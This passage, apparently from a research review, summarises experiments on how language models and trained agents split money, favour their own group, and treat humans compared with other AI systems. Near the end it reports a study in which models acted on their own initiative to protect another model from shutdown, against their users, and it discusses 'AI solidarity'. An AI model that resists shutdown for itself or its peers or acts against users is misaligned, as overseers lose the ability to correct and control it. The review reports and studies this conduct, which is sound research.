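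Repeated games allow a similar test. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more in a given round by defecting, but the other can retaliate in the next round. Nobody can retaliate after the last round. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play ten-round cooperation games against each other and against fixed strategies. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 percent of the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round. Its cooperation doesn't seem to depend on the threat of retaliation, although Affonso notes that the model may not have reasoned about the game ending.

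### What an even split shows

*Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight language models in the dictator game, where the recipient can't reject the split, using ten neutral wordings of the instructions. Most models split the money evenly, whereas people give away about 28 percent on average. When the models didn't split it evenly, they usually gave away more than half.

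The Fehr-Schmidt function predicts an even split when the guilt parameter is above 0.5. A model might also split evenly by default because it has learned that equal shares are a safe answer, and the results favour that explanation for some models. Gemini gave away far more when the prompt measured the money in "BTC" than when it used "Bitcoin", although guilt about the size of a gap should not depend on an abbreviation. Claude and DeepSeek stayed close to an even split under nearly every variation, which fits either a firm default or strong guilt.

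If guilt explained the even splits, it should also appear in tasks where 50 isn't an obvious answer. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put models and 150 people in the position of one of four pirates sharing ten items of treasure. Some questions offered a swap of one pirate's items for another's. People sometimes accepted a swap that helped another pirate but left them worse off, while the models, which included GPT-5.6 Terra, essentially never did. Such a swap doesn't always reduce inequality, so refusing it doesn't prove that a model lacks guilt. Still, these models didn't show the generosity that models often show when they divide money.

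The format of the question can change a model's choice even when the model has nothing at stake. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models for the fairest way to divide goods among people who valued them differently. In one problem, 33 percent of human respondents chose the only division that made everyone equally well off. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other three models never did. When the models instead chose from a list of possible divisions, GPT-4o picked the equal one more than 60 percent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than 70 percent of the time in four of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 still almost never chose it.

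GPT-4o and Claude may therefore have preferred equality but failed to find an equal division. The models' explanations support this, since they often handed out goods one at a time to whoever valued each most, a method that rarely ends in equality. But these choices show only that the models were impartial when dividing goods among others. When the model was itself one of the recipients, it sometimes favoured itself and sometimes sacrificed its own share, while people's answers hardly changed.

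### Paying to punish unfairness

The way language models punish unfair splits suggests that they aren't motivated by comparing their own payoffs with others'. *Outraged AI* compared 4,068 model agents with 1,159 adults in a game where a dictator divided 30 points with a recipient. An onlooker with 10 points could then pay between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the dictator's points to zero.

Suppose the onlooker pays c points after the dictator takes 16 and leaves 14. Under the Fehr-Schmidt function, with envy α and guilt β, the value of punishing minus the value of doing nothing is

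$$-c + \frac{\alpha(6-c)}{2} - \frac{\beta(10-c)}{2}$$

After an even split of 15 each, the 6 in the expression becomes a 5 and the rest stays the same. Moving from an even split to a slightly uneven one therefore raises the value of punishing by only α/2, or 0.4 points for an onlooker with envy of 0.8. Yet the models' punishment jumped at this small step. Once punishing costs 6 points or more, the expression is negative for any positive envy and guilt up to 1, so an onlooker who cared only about its own position would not punish a 16–14 split.

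A rule that dictators must share equally explains the jump much better. The models differed in how firmly they applied it. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 gave more weight to the cost of punishing than GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 did, and GPT-3.5 punished more as that cost rose. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) likewise found that DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored the cost, and that Qwen-2.5 rarely punished anyone.

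Asking models to rate their emotions during the task also made them punish more, and the effect was larger for three of the four models than for people. The experimenters gave the models personas, so the models were partly playing human characters. Neither study compared human dictators with AI dictators, so the results don't show whether a model would enforce the rule on both or only on one.

### Imaginary money and a familiar game

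Nobody paid the models in any of these experiments, and it isn't clear what a model would do with $10. People showed almost no guilt toward a machine when no person would receive its money. Conversely, a model playing for itself may give money away because it has no use for it, which would not be inequity aversion.

However, models treat their own imaginary points as worth something in at least some tasks. When Chen let agents keep points for themselves, those with no shared history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their 10 points, depending on the model. The agents may only have been acting as a player in such a game usually would.

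The ultimatum game is also one of the best-known experiments in economics, and accounts of it are presumably common in training data. Araujo and Uhlig considered whether the models were repeating published results and concluded from the models' rationales that this played little or no role. But a model might still use what it has learned to predict that a human partner will behave like the people in the published experiments and that an AI partner will behave like the purely self-interested player of game theory. That would explain why DeepSeek offered humans half of every sum but offered another AI very little when the sum was large.

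### When a model distrusts a human

A model can also treat a human worse than a machine without any aversion to how much the human has. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents about people who use AI. One set described these people as mostly exploiting others. The models then played a trust game, in which a player with $10 decides how much to send to a partner, the amount triples, and the partner can return some of it.

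Models trained on the hostile documents sent an average of $0.08 to a person whose record showed that they returned little. When a random device with the same record decided how much to return, the models sent $7.19, even though the other player still kept the rest. The record implied the same payoffs for both players in both cases, so neither envy nor guilt explains the difference. The models responded to whether a person or the device controlled the return. The difference was smaller in a second model, OLMo, which sent $1.50 when a person decided and $3.50 when the device did.

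Distrust could also lead a model to demand more from a human in the ultimatum game. An experiment that changes only the partner's label can't distinguish distrust from envy, because the label changes both who makes the decision and who gets the money.

### Newer models

Gu's is the most recent experiment found that varies whether a model's partner in the ultimatum game is human. Chen tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but none of the recipients was human. These models mostly divided points evenly between agents from different groups.

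Results from older models may not hold for newer ones. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50 percent with GPT-4o mini to 1.5 percent with GPT-5 nano, while cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8 percent to 57 percent over four generations. Cooperation also differed by model size, at 6 percent for GPT-5 mini and 48 percent for the larger GPT-5.4. GPT-5 mini made the lowest offers in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, so its low offers to both humans and AI systems may be peculiar to a small model of one generation.

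## Language-model agents in groups, with humans as the other group

The money games pair a language model with one partner at a time. Experimenters can instead have the model divide points between two others, keeping none for itself, to test whether it favours one of them.

### Tajfel's minimal-group task

The social psychologist Henri Tajfel introduced a task of this kind in 1970. The experimenter sorts people into groups at random or by a trivial difference. Psychologists call these groups minimal because their members share only a label. Each person then divides points between two others, knowing only which group each belongs to. The divider gets none of the points, and the recipients never learn who divided them. People still tend to give more to the member of their own group, as Chen and Li's students did.

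The divider chooses from a table of paired payoffs set by the experimenter. In some tables, the other group loses one point for each point the divider's own group gains, and in others it loses more or less. The choices show how much a person will make outsiders lose so that an insider can gain.

### Sixty-four agents and thirteen options

Wang, Gu and colleagues (*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, 2026) gave the task to 64 agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. In one version, the agents formed two groups of 32. In the other, all 64 agents belonged to one group, and the experimenters told them that everyone in the other group was human.

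Each agent chose one of 13 columns from a table. This is the table with an equal exchange rate:

| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of own group | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Member of other group | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 |

Column 7 gives both recipients 12 points. Each step to the left moves one point from the member of the other group to the member of the agent's own group, so a lower column number means more favouritism. In a second table, the other group loses about two points for each point the agent's group gains, and in a third, the other group loses about half a point. As a baseline, the agents also divided points between two members of the same group.

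The next table shows the average column the agents chose. In cells with two numbers, the first is for two members of the agent's own group and the second for two members of the other group.

| Other group's loss per point gained | Two agent groups: mixed pair | Two agent groups: same-group pairs | Agents and humans: mixed pair | Agents and humans: same-group pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 | 4.67 | 6.78, 6.72 | 6.73 | 6.70, 6.86 |
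| 1 | 4.17 | 6.84, 6.88 | 6.72 | 6.91, 6.91 |
| About ½ | 2.84 | 6.78, 6.47 | 6.95 | 7.05, 6.94 |

With two groups of agents and an equal exchange rate, the average choice for one recipient from each group was column 4.17, which gives the agent's own group about 15 points and the other group about 9. When both recipients were from the same group, the average was about 6.9, close to an even split. The agents favoured their own group most when this took the least from the other group, but they still favoured it at the worst exchange rate. Their average there was nearest to column 5, which gives the insider 4 points and takes 5 from the outsider, although column 7 would have left both at zero.

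The favouritism disappeared when the other group was human. The average choice for a mixed pair at the equal rate was 6.72, not significantly different from the baseline, and the other two tables gave the same result. The standard errors still allow for a preference of up to about 0.8 of a column, compared with 2.7 columns when both groups were agents. Swapping the rows of the equal-rate table did not change the pattern, so the agents weren't just favouring whichever recipient came first.

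For example, one agent chose column 7 when both recipients were from the same group, saying that an equal division was fair. With a mixed pair and the lowest exchange rate, it chose column 1, which gave its groupmate 19 points and took 14 from the other student, and said it wanted to support its own group.

### Included in the group, or protected by a rule

The agents may have stopped favouring their own group because they included humans in it, which left no outsiders to disadvantage. Or they may have still seen humans as outsiders but followed a separate rule, presumably learned in training, to treat humans fairly. Wang and colleagues believe a rule suppressed the favouritism.

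The agents favoured their own group again when they no longer believed that the members of the other group were human. This supports the idea of a rule, because it suggests that the agents still tended to favour their own group while a belief about humans suppressed that tendency, rather than that they had stopped caring about the group labels altogether.

The result doesn't prove that the agents were following a rule, though. They may have included the others in their group because they believed the others were human, and then a change in that belief would also have ended the inclusion. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could have agents divide points between a human and an AI from a third group. An agent that counted humans as part of its own group should favour the human, while one that only avoided putting humans at a disadvantage could split the points evenly. Wang and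 colleagues used only two groups, so their agents never faced that choice.

It is also unclear whether the agents acted as AIs or as human characters. Their profiles described them as boarding-school pupils with names, ages and interests. The task prompt left out most of these details but still addressed each agent as a student. An agent playing a schoolchild may treat humans as its own group, in which case the experiment would show how GPT-4o mini plays a human character rather than how it treats humans when acting as an AI.

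Whether an agent includes humans in its own group or only follows a rule about them matters in practice, because a rule protects only those the agent recognises as human. The rule may also cover only some decisions. For example, an agent could avoid giving a human fewer points than another AI system but still ignore the human's interests when nobody has asked it to divide anything.

### Favouritism without envy or guilt

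None of this is inequity aversion in the strict sense, because the agents divided points between others and gave up nothing themselves. The Fehr-Schmidt function doesn't predict the favouritism, since an agent that gets nothing is a total of 24 points behind the two recipients in every column of the equal-rate table but the last.

If the agent instead compares itself only with members of its own group, it is behind only the insider, by 18 points in column 1 and 7 in column 12. An envious agent would choose one of the last two columns to keep that gap small, but the agents did the reverse. Their favouritism looks more like goodwill toward the insider, which is also how Chen and Li explained their students' choices.

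According to the prompt, each agent's final result depended on how others allocated points to it, so an agent might have favoured its group in the hope that its groupmates would do the same. But the prompt described the same incentive when the other group was human, so this hope doesn't easily explain why the favouritism disappeared.

### Labels matter less when giving has a cost

Favouritism between groups of agents may depend on the task. Chen tested 15 OpenAI models with and without the option of keeping points. When the agents had to give all ten points away, as in Wang's experiment, a bare group label produced strong favouritism in most models. Among the twelve models with a clear effect, members of the agent's own group got a median of about 6 points more than outsiders. When the agents could keep points, the difference fell to about 2. For GPT-4o mini, the model Wang and colleagues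 used, the difference fell from 2.7 to 1.5.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. With one model, more than half of the divisions gave all ten points to one recipient, but that share fell to 25 percent when Chen deleted a sentence reminding the agent that it would receive nothing either way. Chen concludes that a free choice between two labelled recipients encourages a model to act as a member of its group.

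A bare group label did not affect how GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave, even when giving was free, but a record of how the groups had treated each other did. After reading a record in which each group had favoured its own members, GPT-6 Astra gave an insider 5.6 points more than an outsider, Sonnet 5.5 gave 5.7 more, and Opus 5.5 gave only 0.8 more. When the record instead showed its own group being generous to the other one, Opus 5.5 gave an outsider 3.2 points more than an insider.

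If models also copy their group when the other group is human, a model that has seen other AI systems put humans last, or treat them well, might do the same. Chen didn't test this.

A model may also refuse the task. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B explicitly declined to divide the points in 10 to 24 percent of trials when it had no assigned personality, and in fewer than 5 percent when it had one. When it divided the points, it modestly favoured its own group. Wang's agents all had assigned personalities, which may have made them more willing to divide points by group than the model would have been without one.

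### "We are" and "they are"

A model could have learned from human writing to favour its own side. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had each of 56 language models complete 2,000 sentences that began with "We are" or "They are". Across the models, the odds of a positive sentence were 93 percent higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115 percent higher after "They are". In the human-written web text that developers use to train such models, the corresponding figures were 68 and 69 percent.

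Hu and colleagues then trained several of the models further on posts by American Republicans and Democrats on Twitter. This widened the gaps between "We are" and "They are" sentences. The odds of being positive were now 361 percent higher for "We are" sentences, and the odds of being negative were 550 percent higher for "They are" sentences. When the researchers removed both the positive "We are" posts and the negative "They are" posts from the training data, the bias in a small model stayed near or below its original level. The partisan models had therefore learned much of their hostility from these kinds of sentences. Among models of the same size, those with extra training to follow instructions were less hostile to "them".

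But these experiments don't show whether a model counts humans as "us" or "them". In human writing, "we" nearly always means a group of people, such as a family, a company or a political party. A model usually learns to speak well of "us" from people, so it could see humanity as its own group. To apply the same habit to AI systems, it would have to think of itself as one of them.

### Whose answers a model follows

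*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested this more directly by telling models that they were AI assistants in a study with other AI assistants and humans. Each of 12 open-weight models answered questions with a single correct answer after seeing seven other participants agree on a wrong one. The researchers measured how often models switched from the answer they had chosen on their own to the wrong one, which was 13.3 percent of the time when the other participants were unlabelled. They also ran versions with arbitrary colour groups and with different families of AI models.

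| How the groups differed | Wrong answer from own group | Wrong answer from other group |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary colours | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The models followed other AI systems more than unlabelled participants (p = 0.0075). They did not follow humans significantly less than unlabelled participants (p = 0.30), but they gave much less weight to participants with the wrong colour or from another model family. As in Wang's experiment, the models did not treat humans the way they treated other outsiders.

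Soffer and colleagues suggest that training to defer to humans may have kept the models from discounting human opinions in this way. Or the models may have assumed that the unlabelled participants were human, in which case the label added no information. The models might also have expected AI assistants to be better than people at science and logic questions. That would explain why they followed AI systems more, but not why they ignored participants with the wrong colour.

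The group effects mostly faded when the models reasoned before answering. The rate for unlabelled participants fell to 6.7 percent, and the majority's group no longer made a significant difference on average, though colour labels still had a small effect. Many current models reason by default, so tests without reasoning may overestimate how much they favour their own kind.

How a model weighs human and machine judgment can also depend on how the experimenter asks. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) first asked eight models from 2023 and 2024 to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm for 27 tasks. Every model gave the human a higher average rating, by 5 to 31 points on a scale from 1 to 100.

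The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by a human and ten by an algorithm, and asked them to bet $100 on the better predictor. One was right 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, and the human was the better predictor in half of the trials. The models tended to bet on the algorithm, even though they had expressed more trust in humans. When the task was predicting students' performance, for example, they bet on the algorithm about 70 percent of the time.

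Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment in January 2026 with GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 models. The average gap in trust was close to zero, but these models rated the algorithm above the human more often than the reverse. Their bets mostly followed the predictors' records, with only a borderline tilt toward the algorithm (p = 0.06). In about 18 months, the stated preference for humans seen in older models had disappeared, as had most of the bias against humans in the bets.

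### Text by models and text with a human label

A language model that favours AI-written text could put humans at a disadvantage even if it never classifies the writers as human or AI. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues had language models choose between products or research papers using two descriptions, one written by a person and one by a model. The models consistently preferred the model-written description, and the researchers warn that this preference could become discrimination against humans in general.

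*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 choices from the later published version, in which five models wrote the descriptions and then chose between them. For products, the models chose GPT-4's description over the human one 77 to 95 percent of the time, while human judges did so 36 percent of the time. The models favoured their own text over other models' text by only 1.9 percentage points, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6. An earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues found that models preferred their own text, but that text also repeated what the model already believed.

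A shared preference for a certain writing style would explain Żatuchin's result without any bias toward AI systems. The models might find model-written prose clearer or more familiar, in which case they would also favour a human who wrote the same way. A person whose product loses out is harmed equally whether the cause is a preference for style or a bias toward AI systems.

When the prompt says whether a human or an AI wrote a text, models can instead favour the human. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had 556 people and 13 AI models judge literary passages. The models favoured text with a human label by 34.3 percentage points, and people did so by 13.7. The models had evidently learned that human authorship counts in a text's favour.

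These findings are compatible, because a model can prefer AI-written prose but give credit to anything with a human's name on it. Wang's agents similarly treated humans fairly as long as they believed them to be human. But labels don't always favour humans, since Soffer's models followed participants labelled as AI more than those labelled as human.

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that giving a job an AI-related title, with every other detail unchanged, raised the average salary estimate from 11 models by about 10 percent. The workers in those jobs are human, so the result shows a preference for AI as a subject rather than for AI systems over people.

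### Acting for another model's benefit

The experiments on points, answers and prose don't show whether a model would act for another AI system's sake. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models it covers sometimes acted on their own initiative to protect another model from shutdown, even when they recognised that model as uncooperative. Going against a user to help another AI system looks like stronger evidence of taking sides than dividing points unevenly.

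The researchers suggest in Fortune (2026) that the models may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or "perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". A general aversion would presumably protect humans too, while solidarity among AI systems would not. Evidence that models protect their peers can't distinguish these explanations without a comparable case in which a human needs protection. The models may also be imitating how people in human writing protect friends or strangers.

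*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines whether models treat one another as beings they can help or harm. Of the five models studied, Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most consideration for other AI systems, followed by Kimi K3. Opus 4.8 was the most likely to support another agent that expressed distress. It was also the most likely to include protections for other models when it designed experiments on them, such as a way to leave the interaction.

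Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both showed more consideration for models from their own family than for other AI systems. The models in Soffer's study also discounted answers from another family, though Żatuchin found no clear preference for a model's own prose. If a system favors its own model family, it may treat an AI from another developer as an outsider as much as it does a human, or more so if a rule protects the human.

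## How training could set whom an AI system compares itself with

Nobody told the language models in the money games whom to compare themselves with, so experimenters have to infer it from the models' behaviour. Designers of simpler agents have specified the reference group by building the comparison into the reward used in training. These agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and gradually favours those that bring more reward.

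### A reference group in the reward formula

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind gave the Fehr-Schmidt function to software agents. Five agents moved around a grid and earned a reward of 1 for each apple they collected. At every step, the researchers subtracted an envy term or a guilt term from each agent's reward, so the agent learned to avoid inequality as well as to collect apples.

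The original function compares final payoffs, but agents in a running game earn their rewards at different moments. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals that fade over time:

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Here $r_j^t$ is what agent j earns at step t, $e_j^t$ is its running total, and $\gamma\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly old rewards fade. If $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.9, an apple adds 1 to the total at first, then 0.9, then 0.81, and so on, for a sum of 10 over time. For an agent that is ahead of everyone else, a guilt of only 0.05 takes away about half the value of each further apple.

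The strongest results came with guilt set to 0.05 and envy set to 5. These values can't be compared with the human averages of 0.29 and 0.43, because the game counts the same gap again at every step.

The agents compared themselves only with the other four agents in the game because the formula's sums covered only those four. The researchers also let each agent see the running totals of all four. A human bystander would have had no term in the formula and no running total for the agents to see.

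In Cleanup, one of the two main games, apples grow only if somebody clears waste from the water supply, and clearing it earns no reward. Self-interested agents stayed in the orchard, and the apples ran out. In groups where all five agents had guilt, two of them regularly cleaned, and the group collected far more apples. Envy didn't help, since punishing someone for eating apples doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

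In the other game, Harvest, apples grow back only if the agents leave enough of them nearby. Guilt helped a little here, but envy helped much more. Agents could give up 1 unit of reward to fire a beam that fined the target 50. With an envy weight of 5 and four other players, an agent that is 10 units behind one of them loses 12.5 units of adjusted reward at every step until the gap closes, so firing the beam is worth losing 1 unit. A single envious agent could stop the others from stripping the trees, but the fines destroyed much of what the group gained.

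Overharvesting brings an immediate reward and does its damage later. The envy and guilt terms both served as early warnings because they imposed a penalty as soon as the overharvesting happened. When the researchers delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared.

Some simpler two-player games bear more directly on how such an agent might treat a human. Agents with guilt pressed a button that gave their own apples to a poorer neighbour, while those with envy pressed one that removed apples from a richer neighbour, although they gained nothing by it. If the designer had included humans in the calculation, the same training would presumably have taught the agents to treat humans in both ways.

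### When a human's payoff is hard to read

To include a human, the formula needs a number for how well the human is doing. Hughes's agents could read each other's rewards directly, which no agent can do with a person. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, removed that access. Each agent learns from its own experience to predict its own reward, then uses what it learned to estimate another agent's reward from what it sees that agent do. An agent that has earned a reward for eating apples infers that another agent eating an apple is doing well.

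In Cleanup with five agents, inequity-averse agents that estimated each other's rewards this way and considered what each could expect to earn next did better than ones that could see the true rewards. Each of these agents did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. With the true rewards and a strong penalty on being ahead, agents stopped eating altogether, because an agent that had just eaten seemed far ahead of one that was cleaning and about to eat.

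The method works best when all the agents value rewards equally. Mohamed and colleagues also tried a version in which two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. The other three judged those two as if they also valued an apple at 1. The two agents ate about as many apples as the rest but ended with about twice the return, and no version of the training corrected for this.

Mohamed and colleagues suggest mixed groups of people and machines as a future use, but a human's rewards differ from an AI system's in kind as well as in size. A system that has never been tired would have no basis in its own experience for counting a human's exhaustion as a loss. Mohamed and colleagues concede that an agent can't use a model of its own reward to estimate the rewards of agents whose rewards come from different events, but they suggest it could correct its estimate by watching what others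 choose.

Differences in reward scale cause problems even when the agents can see every payoff. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, ran Harvest with five agents that earned 0.5 per apple and five that earned 1.5. The low earners were bound to fall behind, and the standard formula's envy penalty was so heavy that they stopped moving. The high earners collected the remaining apples.

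Demir and colleagues proposed measuring each agent's total on a scale from 0, the lowest total it has had so far, to 1, the highest. They also let agents rely on what they could see or hear from neighbours, and gave each agent its own weight so that agents with more influence over the environment could care more about inequality. Together, these three changes made both kinds of agent cooperate.

If the rescaling were applied to humans, it could hide the inequality it should reveal. Suppose a human's total has ranged from 0 to 2 and is now 2, while an AI system's has ranged from 0 to 100 and is now 50. The human scores 1 and the system scores 0.5, so the rescaling ranks the system behind the human, who has a twenty-fifth as much. The extra weight for influential agents has a similar drawback. It multiplies envy as well as guilt, so a powerful AI system would have a stronger incentive both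 to share with poorer humans and to reduce what richer humans have.

### AI that refuses and AI that gives

An AI system could also influence how people treat each other. In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) modelled a population that plays the ultimatum game in fixed roles, like those of employers and job applicants. It has 100 simulated people who only make offers and 100 who only respond, plus some AI systems on either side. A proposer offers 50 or 10 percent of the sum. A responder either insists on 50 percent or will accept 10 percent.

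From time to time, a simulated person looks at another player in the same role, human or AI, and tends to copy that player if the other is earning more. The AI systems never change their strategies; some are generous proposers that always offer half, and others are strict responders that always refuse offers of 10 percent.

When people almost always copied higher earners, 58 strict AI responders were enough to get human proposers to offer half and human responders to insist on it, while generous AI proposers had no effect. When copying was close to random, one strict AI responder was enough to get the same result. One generous AI proposer got the human proposers to offer half, but didn't get all the human responders to insist on it.

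The difference arises because a generous proposer gives half to everyone, including people who would have accepted a tenth, so responders gain nothing from that proposer by holding out for more. A strict responder, however, costs a stingy proposer 90 percent of the sum each time they meet by rejecting the offer.

Song and colleagues then tried AI proposers that know in advance what each responder will accept and offer half only to those who insist on it. About eight of these were enough to spread fairness when copying was strongest. But a purely selfish proposer with the same knowledge would make the same offers, so an AI system can spread fairness among humans without caring about it. In the meantime, it gives the least to the people who ask for the least. The success of these proposers also depended more on the size of the offers. They brought about near-complete fairness in about half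 of the settings that Song and colleagues tried, compared with about 88 percent for mixtures of strict responders and generous proposers.

The model leaves out most of what could go wrong with real people. It allows only two offers, anyone can meet anyone, and people copy a successful machine as readily as a successful person. A real proposer whose offer a machine has refused might resent the machine, or make low offers only to humans. Song and colleagues link the success of the strict responders to disadvantageous inequity aversion, but their simulated people care only about earnings, and the AI systems follow a fixed rule without comparing anything. The result therefore supports having AI systems refuse unfair offers, whatever makes them refuse, but doesn't support giving them envy.

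### Where a language model's reference group could come from

Any reference group a language model has comes from its training, since nobody writes a sum over "all j other than i" into the model. Different parts of that training could lead it to compare itself with different groups.

Models learn first from human text, but later training can change what they take from it. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play three games with an unspecified "participant". They estimated its envy at 0.04 and its guilt at 0.61, compared with 0.16 and 0.24 for people playing the same games. Two small OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, hardly cooperated and played much as self-interested players would. All three models were presumably trained on a lot of the same human writing, so the differences probably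 come more from how OpenAI trained them afterwards.

Much of that later training rewards answers that people rate highly. GPT-4o put others before itself in dilemmas about self-driving cars, which Lu and colleagues suggest may be a result of training to be helpful and harmless. But people who rate answers seldom see a division in which the model gets a share, so training on their ratings can make a model defer to people without making it averse to having more than they do.

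Developers also write documents describing the character they want a model to have. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests. It should also be courteous to other AI agents but not join them in unsafe conduct. OpenAI's Model Spec calls for consistent standards across users, a form of impartiality. Neither document includes an instruction to weigh the model's own payoff against a human's. A model that learned both perfectly would have guidance on how to treat humans and AI systems in many situations, but it would have to work out for itself whether to take less because a human had a smaller share.

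Training documents can change how a model treats people. Kumar and colleagues showed that hostile stories about AI users made models distrust humans. A description in the prompt seems to do less. Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o in its instructions either that it was self-interested or that it balanced self-interest with morality. In both cases, it still cooperated a great deal and paid little attention to what was at stake.

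Finally, developers may train models in groups with other AI agents. If all the recipients in those exercises are AI systems, a model that would share only with AI systems would earn the same reward as one that would also share with humans, so the training would not favour either, as the example with one peer and one human showed. Chen's experiments suggest that a group's past behaviour also matters, since several models favoured their own group only after reading that its members had done so. A model trained among agents that put each other first could pick up that habit without anyone intending it.

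### Training on one game and testing on others

Developers could instead train a model toward a stated preference. Lu and colleagues did this with two copies of GPT-4o, training each on only 400 worked examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds. One copy learned to maximise its own points. The other learned to give equal weight to its own points and to what it would earn if everybody acted as it did, a rule the researchers call Kantian.

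They then estimated envy, guilt and the weight on the Kantian rule from the original three games, two of which were not in the training examples.

| | Envy | Guilt | Weight on the Kantian rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o before training | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Trained on self-interest | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Trained on the Kantian rule | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Guilt fell by almost two thirds in the self-interested copy, although neither set of examples mentioned it. Training on one kind of decision can evidently change how a model divides things in other decisions. This could help a developer who wants to instil a preference, but it also means that a developer who trains a model to bargain hard can't assume its fairness elsewhere will stay the same.

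The transfer was also uneven. In the most lopsided ultimatum game, the proposer could keep 85 points and offer 15, and a refusal left both players with 10. The self-interested copy refused every time, which lost it 5 points and deprived the other player of 75. An envious agent would do the same, but the examples had taught the opposite. Before the training, GPT-4o had accepted the offer in about half of the trials. The copy may have learned a pattern of moves from the prisoner's dilemma without fully learning the reason for them. Its near-zero envy estimate doesn't show this because it summarises all three games in one number.

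Lu and colleagues also tested the two copies on other kinds of decision. In dilemmas about cars that might sacrifice their passengers, the self-interested copy became less willing to buy such a car when family members were inside, while the Kantian copy treated everyone alike. The copies also set different prices in a simulated market. The training therefore carried over to new kinds of decision, but nobody tested whether it would carry over to new kinds of partner, and the prompts didn't specify whether the other participant was a human or an AI system.

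*MoralReason* (2025) similarly criticizes an earlier experiment by Tennant and colleagues because its test games were too much like the training games to prove that the model had learned anything general. An adequate test of the reference group would keep the game the same and change the partner. For example, a developer could train a model to share with AI systems and then see what it offers humans, or the other way round. A limited search found no such experiment on inequity aversion.

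### Learning guilt from a teacher

People can learn guilt even as adults. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* describes two online experiments, each with 200 American adults. Participants first responded to ultimatum game offers of 10 to 90 percent of the money. They often refused the smallest shares and seldom the largest.

The participants then made the same decisions for somebody else, called the Teacher, and after each one they learned what the Teacher would have preferred. For half of the participants, the Teacher objected only to getting less, while for the other half, the Teacher also objected to getting more. Afterwards everyone played for themselves again.

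Participants whose Teacher objected to getting more afterwards gave up real gains by turning down more of the offers that favoured them. Compared with the other group, their refusals rose by about 10 percentage points for a 70 percent share and 15 points for a 90 percent share.

In the second experiment, participants got no feedback on the most extreme offers. Those who had learned to refuse offers of about 70 percent of the money still became more likely to refuse offers of 90 percent, by about 12 percentage points relative to the other group. They seem to have inferred what the Teacher cared about, not just memorised which offers to refuse. A statistical model that separately updated its estimates of the Teacher's envy and guilt fitted their decisions better than one that learned a response to each kind of offer.

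The journal eLife, which published the experiments, rates the evidence as incomplete. Both Teachers objected to getting less, and the study had no neutral Teacher for comparison. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore be due to participants with the more selfish Teacher learning to accept offers that favoured them. In that case, a Teacher's example can weaken guilt as well as strengthen it.

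For an AI system, the more important gap is that the kind of partner never varied. The participants learned from one anonymous Teacher and then faced a series of anonymous proposers, whom they took to be people. Learning how strongly someone dislikes unequal splits doesn't reveal whom that person compares themselves with. If only neighbours appeared, a Teacher who refused to get more than a neighbour but happily got more than a stranger would give the same feedback as one who refused to get more than anyone. The researchers say that the Teacher's identity, and whether it matches the learner's, remains to be studied. A language model learning from human raters is in a similar position, except that it also differs in kind from its teachers.

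### Four aims for a developer

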